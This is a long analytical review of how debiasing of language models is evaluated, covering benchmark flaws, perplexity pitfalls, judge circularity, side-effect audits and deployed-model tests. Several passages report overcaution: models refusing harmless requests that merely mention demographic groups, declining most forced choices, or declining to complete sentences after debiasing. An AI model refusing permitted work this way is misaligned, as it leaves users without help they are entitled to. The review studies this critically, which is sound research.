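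Separating the effects of debiasing and compression requires testing four versions of the model: the original and compressed models, each with and without debiasing. A team that compares only the untreated original with a debiased, compressed model cannot tell which step caused a change.

A debiasing method should also be compared with other uses of the same compute. The Debias-SparseGPT experiments allow one such comparison, between the 7-billion-parameter Qwen with half its weights removed and the dialogues added, and the uncompressed Phi-4-Mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters. The two models have roughly the same number of weights left to run.

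| | MMLU | BBQ | UnQover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, half pruned with debiasing | 54.2 | 78.6 | 47.3 |
| Phi-4-Mini, uncompressed | 66.2 | 82.8 | 39.9 |

Phi, the small model, does better on general knowledge and BBQ but worse on UnQover. Anyone who needs a model of this size would have good reason to choose it, although a comparison of only pruning methods would not include it.

The two models may still differ in speed. Proskurina and colleagues timed only the two-in-four pattern, and only on Qwen, where it raised output from 27.5 to 73.1 tokens per second. Removing half the weights should at most about double the speed, so something else probably differed between the two runs. They did not time the one-in-four pattern that produced Llama's score of 60.5, so it is unclear whether that version saves any time.

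## Human ratings and checks on the measures themselves

Most of the comparisons so far rely on automatic scores, some of which people can check by reading the text. *Unified Detoxifying and Debiasing in Language Generation via Inference-time Adaptive Optimization* reports such a check for its gender experiment with GPT-2. Three annotators rated 200 samples from each of three models for fluency and bias, each on a scale from 1 (least) to 5 (most).

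| | Perplexity | Language modelling score | Fluency, rated by people | Overall bias, automatic | Bias, rated by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 11.35 | 68.85 | 4.03 | 2.77 | 3.60 |
| A-INLP | 18.40 | 68.74 | 2.03 | 2.33 | 3.04 |
| UDDIA-b | 12.66 | 71.75 | 3.82 | 1.64 | 2.88 |

The annotators' agreement had a kappa of 0.63, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. If chance alone would make them agree half the time, they actually agreed about 82% of the time.

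Perplexity ranks the three models for fluency in the same order as the annotators did, but the language modelling score does not. That score is almost the same for GPT-2 and A-INLP, although A-INLP often produced ill-formed text and its fluency rating was only half that of GPT-2.

Perplexity was still a poor guide to how much worse the text had become. In a second round of ratings, on toxic language, DExperts' perplexity was 7.0 points higher than GPT2-Large's, but its fluency rating was only 0.15 lower (3.71 against 3.86). A-INLP's perplexity also rose by about seven points, but its fluency rating fell by 2.00. A-INLP started from a lower perplexity, so its relative rise was larger (62% against 27%), but that doesn't account for a loss of fluency 13 times as large. The two rounds may not be fully comparable, since people who see badly broken text may use the scale differently.

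The annotators also saw less difference in bias between the two debiasing methods. A-INLP achieved 39% of UDDIA-b's reduction on the automatic measure and 78% on the human one. The human figure may not be the better one, because the paper defines social bias as a difference between the texts a model produces about different groups, and someone who reads one text at a time cannot see that difference. If a model described every man as a nurse and every woman as a manager, each text might look free of stereotypes on its own. Annotators could judge bias better if they saw matched sets of texts about each group.

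### How perplexity can fall without better text

In the toxicity experiment, UDDIA had a perplexity of 22.64 at one setting, lower than GPT2-Large's 25.45. The paper suggests that the method steers the model towards more natural sentences. But people rated UDDIA's text as slightly less fluent than GPT2-Large's (3.77 against 3.86), though the rated UDDIA text may have come from a looser setting with a perplexity of 26.92. A simpler explanation for the low perplexity is the "redo" step, which regenerates any text whose perplexity is above a threshold, so the experiment used perplexity both to select the text and to grade it.

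Repetition can lower perplexity much further. Suppose a sentence of ten tokens has a perplexity of 20, and the model then writes it three more times. The scoring model soon recognises the pattern and gives each repeated token a probability of, say, 0.9. The perplexity of the whole text is then

$$\exp\left(\frac{10 \ln 20 - 30 \ln 0.9}{40}\right) \approx 2.3$$

so a text that no reader would want gets an excellent score.

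Predictable wording has a similar effect, and the predictable word may be the stereotyped one. In the earlier pronoun example, the original model gave "she" a probability of 0.6, and perplexity at that word was 2.59. If a changed model always wrote "she" and the original model scored the result, perplexity would fall to 1/0.6, or 1.67, so the more stereotyped text would seem more fluent.

Perplexity is even less informative for instruction-tuned models, which developers train to answer requests. This training can make a model worse at predicting Wikipedia articles while making its answers more useful. A polite refusal is also fluent and easy to predict, so a model that declined every request could have a very low perplexity.

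For many closed models, evaluators cannot calculate perplexity on held-out text because they need the probability of every token, and providers often return only the generated text or the probabilities of a few likely tokens. Evaluators can use an open model to score the closed model's output, but an unusual and apt phrase will then worsen the score if the open model gives it a low probability.

### What evaluators use instead

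Many recent studies replace perplexity with tests of knowledge or reasoning. Raj and colleagues did this, and argue that a method that lowers bias by making a model vague or evasive would also make it fail these tests. This may explain the low accuracy of DebiasLLMs and BiasEdit in their comparison.

A model can answer multiple-choice questions well and still write poorly or refuse to write. With training and revision combined, Llama-3.1-8B kept its reasoning accuracy but mostly declined to complete the sentences in the free-text experiment. Raj and colleagues concede that their models may only have become better at producing output that scores well on benchmarks. They did not test dialogue or multi-step reasoning.

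Diversity measures catch repetition. A common one divides the number of different adjacent word pairs in a text by the total number of pairs. A sentence of ten different words scores 1, while four copies of it in a row score 10/39, or 0.26, so the repeated text scores badly here even though it scored well on perplexity. But a string of random words would also score close to 1, so diversity doesn't measure whether a text makes sense.

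A model judge can assess sense and relevance directly. When Raheem had small models write one word at a time, the judge's fluency rating for Llama 3.2 with Best-of-N fell to 0.14 out of 1, so the judge can evidently detect incoherent text. It is less useful for measuring small differences between good texts. In a test where GPT-4o-mini filled in a single missing word in English, the model's fluency rating was already 0.954 without debiasing and between 0.988 and 0.994 with it.

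### What StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs contain

Bias benchmarks also have problems. In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021) examined random samples of 100 items from StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs and WinoBias, and all 120 WinoGender templates. They looked for unclear or irrelevant stereotypes, mismatched groups, grammatical errors and similar faults.

| | Items with no fault (%) | Items with no fault or only basic errors (%) |
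|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, choice of word | 6 | 10 |
| StereoSet, choice of next sentence | 0 | 9 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 3 | 7 |
| WinoGender | 58 | 59 |

The second column also includes items whose only problems are basic ones, such as typing errors or inconsistent sentence structure. Its values are barely higher than those in the first column, so correcting the language would not fix most items.

The paper's title refers to a StereoSet item that starts with a remark about liking Norwegian salmon and continues with a sentence about an exchange student. StereoSet classes the item as a test of racial bias. One CrowS-Pairs item compares betting on a Scottish horse with betting on an American one. Another has two versions of a sentence in which Vince has very little money because he is "poor" or "rich", but only "poor" makes sense.

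Some items contain a real stereotype but don't test the harmful part of it. One StereoSet item compares "The mother was caring" with "The mother was mean". A harmful belief would be that mothers are more caring than fathers, and a test that mentions only mothers cannot detect it.

Blodgett and colleagues also question why 50 should count as unbiased, since nobody balanced the items to make it so. Suppose that 30% of the items are like the one about Vince, and a competent model picks the supposed stereotype on 90% of them because the alternative is absurd. If the other items are valid, a model without any bias would score

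$$0.3 \times 90 + 0.7 \times 50 = 62$$

which is about what GPT-2 scores on StereoSet's gender items. To get a perfect 50, a model would have to score 33 on the valid items, which means preferring the opposite of the stereotype twice as often as the stereotype. The 30% is only an assumption, but it shows that a method can move the score to 50 by introducing a new bias.

### Whether the benchmarks agree

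If two benchmarks measure the same bias, they should rank models similarly. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, tested this for gender bias on 19 versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT. The rank correlation between StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs was 0.33, which was not statistically significant. It rose to 0.45 after they edited or removed faulty items.

The remaining disagreement came partly from differences in subject matter. Roles and behaviours, such as who washes the dishes, made up 53.5% of the CrowS-Pairs items but only 22.0% of the StereoSet items. When Zakizadeh and Pilehvar gave four kinds of stereotype equal weight, the correlation rose to 0.67.

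For choosing a debiasing method, it matters more whether the benchmarks agree on the effect of debiasing. Fifteen of the 19 versions were debiased and can be compared with the untreated models they came from. The benchmarks disagreed about whether the score had moved closer to 50 for five of the 15 before the reweighting and for six after it, even though the correlation was higher after it. Some of the score changes were tiny, but others were larger. Before the reweighting, for example, a projection method lowered BERT-base's StereoSet score from 62.2 to 56.6 but raised its CrowS-Pairs score from 56.0 to 57.4.

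Newer models show a similar split. In their forced-choice tests, Marcuzzi and colleagues subtracted the share of choices for one option from the share for the other, so a gap of 0 means no preference and 1 means the model always chose the same option. Across their ten main models, the published gender gaps on StereoSet correlate at 0.92 with those on RedditBias but at −0.21 with those on BBQ. For example, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3.6-35B have nearly equal gaps on StereoSet (0.59 and 0.57) but gaps of 0.06 and 0.34 on BBQ. Models had to choose the more unusual of two statements on both StereoSet and RedditBias, so much of the agreement between those two tests may come from the shared task.

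The instructions in a prompt can affect measured bias as much as the choice of benchmark. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had a StereoSet gap of 0.65 when prompted to reason step by step and 0.00 when prompted to answer directly. An evaluator who used only direct answers would have missed the gap.

Marcuzzi and colleagues conclude that the share of neutral answers is also an unreliable sign of fairness. In scenarios about granting an advantage, Llama-3.1-70B declined to choose 91.9% of the time when given that option, and the gap in its remaining answers was 0.33, down from 0.77 without the option. On another test, which asked who was more likely to have written a toxic sentence, gpt-oss-120b declined 48% of the time, but its remaining answers became more one-sided, with the gap rising from 0.85 to 1.00.

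That conclusion needs some qualification, because Llama's gap over all of its answers was less than 0.03 and users would seldom see it, while the same gap for gpt-oss-120b was still 0.52. Evaluators need both the share of neutral answers and the balance among the remaining answers to tell these cases apart.

### From associations to decisions

Some bias scores are computed from a model's internal vectors rather than its output. WEAT, the word-level test on which SEAT is based, uses cosine similarity, which is higher when two vectors point in more similar directions. WEAT takes a word's average similarity to one set of words, such as "he" and "man", and subtracts its average similarity to a second set, such as "she" and "woman". A positive result means the word is closer to the first set.

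*Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) compared the WEAT scores of word vectors with unfairness in systems built on them, for several tasks and languages. The two rose together only in very restricted settings, and in many cases the correlation was negative or absent. The paper recommends measuring bias in the application itself.

Part of the mismatch arose because the tests measured different biases. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with WEAT word lists drawn from the application tests. The correlation became moderate to high for WinoBias but stayed close to zero for hate speech detection. Even at a WEAT score of 0, an accuracy gap of about 0.1 on a 0-to-1 scale remained on WinoBias.

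The choice of test data can also make an internal measure of bias appear linked to bias in an application. Earlier work found a strong correlation between the two when both were measured on the same dataset. When *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) took the internal measure on a different dataset, the measure explained only 2.5% of the variation in application bias. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) found that a variant of WEAT was strongly related to bias in classifying people's professions and that CrowS-Pairs was less strongly related, but it compared only five models.

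Those studies used older systems. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested eight recent models with Chilean surnames, some of which are associated with the country's elite. In the first test, each model divided 100 points among levels of social status for a given surname. Gemini 3.6 Flash gave elite surnames 62 more high-status points than common ones. In the second test, the models scored 192 invented profiles for decisions such as hiring and legal aid, with only the name changed. For Gemini and four other models, the difference in scores between elite and common surnames was reliably smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation.

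Across the eight models, the correlation between association and effect on decisions was 0.20. A strong link remains possible because, with so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.59 to 0.79. The surnames might also matter more when models have less to go on. These profiles contained four kinds of relevant evidence, whereas Marcuzzi and colleagues found the strongest preferences when such evidence was missing and models had to compare people directly. In this test, though, Gemini's decisions showed almost no unfairness, so a method that erased its association would have had little effect on their fairness.

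### Can a flawed benchmark still be useful?

Researchers still use the criticised benchmarks. *DebiasRAG*, from May 2026, reports results on StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs and SEAT. Meade and colleagues had defended a limited use of these benchmarks in their survey, arguing that they can show that a model is biased but not that it is unbiased. Marcuzzi and colleagues go further and argue that standard benchmarks expose bias well if they force models to make direct comparisons.

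This defence works reasonably well for someone looking for problems. A model that consistently prefers stereotypes on valid items has a bias that deserves attention, whatever other tests find. But that person first has to identify the valid items, because invalid ones, like the one about Vince, can also produce a high overall score.

The defence is much weaker for debiasing, where the usual claim is that a bias has shrunk. A lower score may mean only that the method changed the part of the bias the benchmark covers, a false negative that Zakizadeh and Pilehvar warn of. Agreement between several benchmarks with different tasks and subject matter would be better evidence, especially if one resembles the model's intended use.

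### When the judge grades its own choices

In Raheem's study, GPT-4o-mini rated words during debiasing and also graded the results. An error in its ratings can therefore affect both the choice of word and the grade that word receives. Suppose eight candidate words are equally fair, but GPT-4o-mini's fairness ratings contain random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest rating will be about 0.07 above the true value on average. If the method picks that word and reuses its rating as the grade, fairness will appear to improve by about 0.07 even though it hasn't changed. For comparison, Best-of-N with eight candidates raised GPT-4o-mini's fairness rating in the English fill-in test by 0.05.

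The problem is greater for Sequential, which revises a word up to five times, stopping once the judge rates its fairness at 0.8 or higher. Sequential's average ratings in the English test were between 0.87 and 0.92 for all four models. These averages mainly show that the revisions usually reached the judge's threshold.

GPT-4o-mini was also one of the four models that wrote the text, and Raheem acknowledges that it may have favoured its own output. Such favouritism probably explains little of the result, because Sequential raised the ratings of the other three models by 0.34 to 0.36, almost as much as GPT-4o-mini's 0.39. In the open-ended test, the judge guided the choice of single words and then rated the whole texts, and the gain for GPT-4o-mini was only 0.18. The smaller gain could mean that some of the improvement is specific to the ratings that guided the method, though the test had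 only ten prompts.

The same problem can arise with simpler classifiers. The Trigger method searches for added words that reduce the gap in Regard ratings. In the experiment with GPT2-Large, it cut that gap by more than two thirds, but the toxicity gap, which it did not target, widened.

A separate judge removes this circularity but can still be wrong. In Ferrara's compression study, two judges differed widely on how many of the same model's answers contained stereotypes. Raheem did not compare the judge's ratings with human ones and lists this as a limitation. Such a comparison has to include text from both the base model and the debiased model, because debiasing may change how often the judge makes mistakes.

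Suppose 10% of a model's answers are biased, and a judge flags 90% of the biased answers and 5% of the others. It will flag 13.5% of all answers. A debiasing method then makes the biased answers subtler but no rarer, so the judge catches only half of them. The share flagged falls to 9.5%, which looks like a 30% improvement. If people had checked the judge only on the base model's answers, they would have found it fairly accurate and missed the problem.

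## Audits of side effects and reports on deployed models

A benchmark for gender bias will not show whether a debiasing method has made a model more prejudiced about religion. To find such side effects, evaluators have to test the debiased model on things the method was not meant to change.

### Does reducing one bias increase another?

In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, an audit from November 2025, Chand, Baca and Ferrara tested how debiasing a model for one category affects the others. They applied four debiasing methods to each of ten models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, from seven families including Llama, Gemma and Qwen. Each method targeted gender, profession, race and religion in turn, giving 160 interventions. After each one, they tested the model on all four categories of StereoSet, using the items that ask which sentence should come next. This gave 640 evaluations,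 160 on the targeted category and 480 on the other three.

Logit steering and activation patching are both projection methods in this audit, despite their names. Logit steering removed the bias direction at one layer, and activation patching removed it at the last five. BiasEdit changed some of the weights in one layer. The fourth method put an instruction and a few examples of unbiased statements before the text.

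BiasEdit lowered the targeted stereotype score in 72.5% of its 40 runs, prompting in 45%, activation patching in 42.5% and logit steering in 35%. These figures overstate success because any fall counted, even a tiny one or one that took the score further below 50. A method that moved scores at random would succeed about half the time. Only BiasEdit clearly beat that rate, and it was trained on StereoSet examples.

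ICAT, which also accounts for language modelling, improved significantly on the targeted category in 33 of 160 interventions (20.6%). It worsened significantly in about 151 of 480 evaluations of other categories (31.5%). Chand and colleagues conclude that "every debiasing intervention comes with trade-offs".

The two percentages are hard to compare because one counts improvements and the other counts losses. A reader would also need to know how often the targeted category got worse and how often the others got better. The published averages suggest that the methods damaged the models in general, which is a simpler explanation than one bias replacing another. The ICAT score for profession fell by an average of 3.16 points when the methods targeted profession and 3.20 points when they targeted race.

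A loss of language ability would lower a model's ICAT even if its stereotypes stayed the same. For example, a model with a language modelling score of 95 and a stereotype score of 60 has an ICAT of 76. If the language modelling score drops to 91, ICAT falls by 3.2 points. The language modelling score fell in seven of the ten models, and it generally fell more in the smaller ones.

The largest effects on untargeted categories, both good and bad, appeared in religion. Chand and colleagues suggest that this is because models link religion closely to gender, ethnicity and occupation, but they note that the small number of religion items, 78, could also explain it. With so few items, one changed preference moves the stereotype score by 1.3 points. At a language modelling score of 95, that moves ICAT by 2.4 points, about three quarters of the average losses for profession.

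The team ran both projection methods at only one strength, which removed the entire measured direction. A weaker setting might have done less damage. They also found each direction in the final layer's vectors but subtracted it mostly at earlier layers, where the same direction may represent something else. Some of the poor results may therefore come from this implementation rather than from projection itself.

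The audit's evidence supports the claim that debiasing small models often has side effects and that their direction is hard to predict. Some interventions lowered stereotype scores on both the targeted category and the others. BiasEdit produced the three largest of these beneficial side effects. The language modelling score also rose in two of those cases, but fell by more than 20% in the third. The audit takes its title from a 1997 optimisation theorem, which shows that no search algorithm beats the others when results are averaged over all possible problems. The theorem does not imply that less gender bias must mean more religious bias, because the audit covers only four categories of stereotype.

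Raj and colleagues found mostly beneficial effects in a test on Llama-3.1-8B. They taught the model their psychological interventions with examples about gender and then measured other kinds of bias, which fell by up to 14.8%. Their introduction gives this figure in percentage points, but their results section defines it as a reduction relative to the untreated model. The untreated model's average bias across the five benchmarks was 15.1, so a cut of 14.8% would leave 12.9, whereas a cut of 14.8 points would leave 0.3.

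The two studies may have different results because they use different methods. Raj and colleagues teach a general procedure, which starts by asking whether a statement relies on a stereotype. That question is not specific to gender, so a model can also apply it to age or religion. A projection removes one direction from the model's vectors, along with any other information that lies along it. However, Raj and colleagues tested the transfer from only one category in one model, so it is too early to say that teaching a procedure generally avoids harmful side effects.

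### Removing toxic language can widen gaps between groups

Detoxification methods try to stop a model from producing insults, threats and slurs. In an early study, *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) found that these methods also unintentionally affected how well a model handles harmless text by or about minorities. They applied four such methods to a medium-sized GPT-2. They compared harmless tweets in African American English with versions of the same tweets in what they call White-aligned English. They also collected harmless tweets that mention minority identities, with words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

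PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on the White-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on the tweets that mention minorities. The gap grew as detoxification became stronger. Untreated GPT-2 had about three times as high a perplexity on African American English as on White-aligned English. With GeDi, which uses a smaller model to steer the main one, that ratio rose to nearly 400 at the strongest setting.

The team also gave the models the first halves of 100 tweets and asked crowdworkers to compare the continuations with those of the untreated model. Text quality fell more when the tweet was in African American English, and the detoxified models were especially likely to change the subject.

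The likely cause is the training data. All four methods use comments that people have labelled as toxic or harmless. Annotators who are unfamiliar with African American English often mistake it for toxic language, and many truly toxic comments mention the minorities they attack. A classifier trained on such labels treats the dialect and the identity words themselves as signs of toxicity.

These effects do not appear with every method or on every measure. *Unified Detoxifying and Debiasing in Language Generation via Inference-time Adaptive Optimization* compares several detoxifiers on GPT2-Large, using the same gendered prompts as in its test of A-INLP and Trigger.

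| | Prompts leading to toxic text (%) | Perplexity gap between genders | Regard gap (%) | Toxicity gap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-Large | 71.4 | 5.50 | 0.81 | 20.6 |
| DAPT | 52.6 | 6.35 | 0.77 | 25.1 |
| PPLM | 70.9 | 10.46 | 0.73 | 27.4 |
| DExperts | 19.7 | 6.26 | 0.87 | 20.0 |
| UDDIA, detoxifying only | 28.3 | 2.84 | 1.14 | 24.6 |
| UDDIA, detoxifying and debiasing | 10.0 | 3.10 | 0.24 | 15.4 |

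DAPT, PPLM and DExperts all widened the perplexity gap, while the Regard and toxicity gaps widened in some cases and narrowed in others. PPLM hardly reduced toxicity and widened the toxicity gap. DExperts prevented most of the toxic text but left the Regard and toxicity gaps almost unchanged. The version of UDDIA that targets both toxicity and bias reduced toxicity and all three gaps, so the two aims are compatible, but it took 0.70 seconds per token, compared with 0.05 for the untreated model.

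### When equal treatment is the wrong answer

Most bias benchmarks reward a model for ignoring group membership, but sometimes the correct answer depends on it. For example, the US military draft applies to men but not to women. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks and found that a model blind to group differences would do well on 32 of them.

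They wrote eight sets of 2,000 questions to test what the others miss. Four sets concern facts, such as the law, and four concern values. In half of each set, the groups differ in a relevant way. For example, one question asks whether a Lakota tribal member or a white American should avoid wearing a war bonnet at a costume contest. In the other half, the groups have no such difference. The counterpart question is about a tiara, and the correct answer is that both people are free to wear it.

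Let $A$ be the number of questions on which the model correctly distinguishes between the groups, out of the 1,000 that call for it. Let $W$ be the number of equal-treatment questions on which it wrongly singles out one group. The two measures are

$$\text{DiffAware} = \frac{A}{1000}, \qquad \text{CtxtAware} = \frac{A}{A + W}$$

One of the two new measures falls when a model ignores real differences between groups, and the other falls when it treats groups differently everywhere. Random answers score one third on both. Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on BBQ and DiscrimEval, where 1 is ideal, but seldom reached 0.75 on the new measures.

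Wang and colleagues then tried four debiasing prompts on three of the larger models in their study. DiffAware scores fell in nearly every case, most of all on questions about values. They also fell on factual questions, where a model that had correctly said that women were overrepresented in an occupation would answer "neither gender" after being asked to be fair. The exception was a set of questions about which religious groups could claim asylum. The team suspects that the prompts made models more willing to grant one group's claim instead of rejecting both.

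One of the four prompts includes a statement that considering any protected characteristic is illegal and an instruction to answer as if the question had not revealed any. A model that follows this instruction cannot answer many of the questions correctly. The result shows that such wording is unsafe for general use, but not that the model has lost the ability to recognise differences.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, repeated the test in October 2026 on ten models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. They used the four question sets about values, had each model answer again after a follow-up prompt, and averaged the results over three such prompts. Two of the prompts asked the model to avoid bias and the third only repeated the question, so the average probably understates the effect of a debiasing instruction. DiffAware still fell in 33 of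 the 40 combinations of model and question set.

Overall accuracy is a more balanced measure because it counts both halves of each set equally. It fell in 21 combinations, rose in 18 and stayed the same in one. GPT-5.6 Luna's scores on the affirmative action questions, which ask whether a group needs extra help to enter an occupation, show how this can happen. The middle column is calculated from the other two.

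| GPT-5.6 Luna, affirmative action | Correct when groups differ (%) | Correct when they do not (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 76.8 | 44.0 | 60.4 |
| Second answer after self-debiasing | 24.8 | 90.7 | 57.7 |
| Two-stage method | 89.7 | 14.0 | 51.9 |

Self-debiasing barely changed overall accuracy, but it replaced one kind of error with another. The model stopped recommending help both where nobody needed it and where a group was underrepresented. On questions about cultural appropriation, the same model already treated groups equally in 96% of the cases that called for it, so there was little room for improvement. Overall accuracy on these questions fell from 67.9% to 55.7%.

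The last row of the table shows the remedy that Zhang and colleagues propose, in which the model first classifies group membership as relevant or irrelevant to the situation and then answers. Across the ten models, this gave the highest DiffAware score in 28 of 40 combinations. But GPT-5.6 Luna classified membership as relevant in 96.7% of the affirmative action questions, when it was relevant in 50%, so it did worse overall than with no intervention. Some other models did better, and GLM-5.1 improved from 55.2% to 71.0% on the same questions.

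A debiasing prompt can lead one model to draw fewer distinctions and another to draw more. For example, self-debiasing raised GLM-5.1's DiffAware score from 13.1% to 49.5% on questions about which of two phrases is more harmful, with almost no increase in wrongful distinctions.

Training may work better than prompting. In *DART*, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) raised the accuracy of Llama-3-8B on difference-awareness questions from 39.0% to 68.8% with about four hours of training on one graphics card. They found that more accurate answers can come with more harmful explanations, and added a step to find and repair those explanations. They caution that their toxicity classifiers and AI judges were not built for answers that mention a group for good reason.

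What counts as over-correction depends partly on values. The affirmative action questions are based on the view that underrepresented groups deserve help in entering well-paid occupations. Someone who rejects that view could regard the self-debiased answers of GPT-5.6 Luna as an improvement. Wang and colleagues accept this and advise users to choose the question sets that match their aims. The factual sets are harder to dispute, because it is an error to answer that no difference exists when one does.

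### Refusals and "unknown" answers

A model can also avoid biased statements by not answering. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that some models refused harmless requests just because they contained words for demographic groups, which limits ordinary discussion of those groups. Models also often protected prominent racial and religious groups from harmful requests more strongly than they protected people with disabilities.

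Raw refusal rates can mislead because the share of harmful prompts differs between groups. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful prompts and 5% of harmless ones, whichever group they mention. If 80% of the prompts about one group are harmful, the model refuses 73% of all prompts about that group. If only 20% of the prompts about another group are harmful, it refuses 22%. The 51-point gap comes entirely from the mix of prompts in the test set. Evaluators should compare groups on harmful and harmless prompts separately.

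BBQ raises a similar problem, because "unknown" is the wrong answer when the text settles the question. Suppose a model answers every such question correctly, and half of the correct answers match a stereotype. After debiasing, it changes a fifth of its answers to "unknown", split evenly between the two halves. It still gives equal numbers of stereotyped and anti-stereotyped answers, so a bias score based on the difference does not change, but accuracy falls from 100% to 80%.

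A developer's report that gives only a bias score would hide this loss. Readers need bias and accuracy scores for both ambiguous questions and questions whose text contains the answer. To see how much the model lost through mitigation, they also need the same four scores for the model before mitigation.

### What tests of deployed models can show

Outsiders can usually test only the finished version of a commercial model. In January 2025, Wang and colleagues asked Google's Gemini to suggest actors for the role of the last emperor of China without relying on stereotypes. Its suggestions included Benedict Cumberbatch and Oscar Isaac. This is over-correction, but one exchange is not enough to tell whether the instruction, the model's training or chance produced it.

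Another approach is to compare successive models from one company. In *Harm Laundering in GPT Models*, Wyer, Black and Al Moubayed (2026) collected 450,000 completions from OpenAI models ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-5. They prompted the models with openings such as "Women can" and "Why are women so", and with matching openings about men and about people in general. They count 15 models, but two of these are GPT-5 with and without a system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to the model).

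One clear improvement was that groups of completions about rape, which were common in the older models and often appeared in text about women, had disappeared by GPT-4. Other differences between the genders remained or reversed. Completions about men were slightly more positive in GPT-2 and GPT-3, by 0.03 to 0.10 standard deviations, but completions about women were more positive in GPT-4 and GPT-5, by 0.31 to 0.57. A test that measures only whether a model demeans women would show an improvement, even though the gap between the genders had grown.

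GPT-5 without a system prompt also refused more of the openings about women (11.5%) than of those about men (0.6%), so the remaining completions are not a fair sample of how it treats the two groups.

Wyer and colleagues argue that safety training has turned open discrimination into forms that toxicity classifiers miss. Their main statistical evidence is a correlation of 0.55 between release date and the gap in Regard ratings between genders. For Detoxify, a toxicity classifier, the correlation was −0.23 and not statistically significant. With 15 data points, the 95% confidence intervals run from roughly 0.05 to 0.83 and from −0.66 to 0.32. These intervals overlap, so the evidence that the two measures followed different trends is weak. Models from the same family also resemble one another, which makes the true uncertainty larger.

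In one of Wyer and colleagues' most prominent examples, GPT-5 named breast cancer in 701 of 10,000 completions about men and in none about women. This is a real difference in content, but its harm is less clear. Wyer and colleagues see it as erasing a women's health issue. Another reading is that the prompt "Men can" tends to elicit facts that might surprise a reader, and many people do not know that men can get breast cancer. In the completion that Wyer and colleagues quote, the model lists questions the user might have meant, including whether men can get the disease.

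More seriously, no one can tell from this comparison what caused the changes, because GPT-2 and GPT-5 differ in size, training data and purpose as well as in safety training. GPT-2 continues a sentence, whereas GPT-5 treats the same words as a message from a user. An experiment such as Anthropic's test of feature steering avoids this problem by changing only one setting in the model.

Wang and colleagues tested two versions of five open models, one trained only to predict text and one with instruction tuning. The tuned versions scored higher on both DiffAware and CtxtAware, so the whole process of turning a text predictor into an assistant does not have to weaken its ability to make useful distinctions, even though debiasing prompts often do. The comparison cannot separate the effect of safety training from that of the rest of the tuning.

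Computing cost is even harder to observe from outside. Anyone can time an answer from GPT-5, but they would need to time a version without debiasing on the same hardware to tell how much of the wait comes from debiasing.
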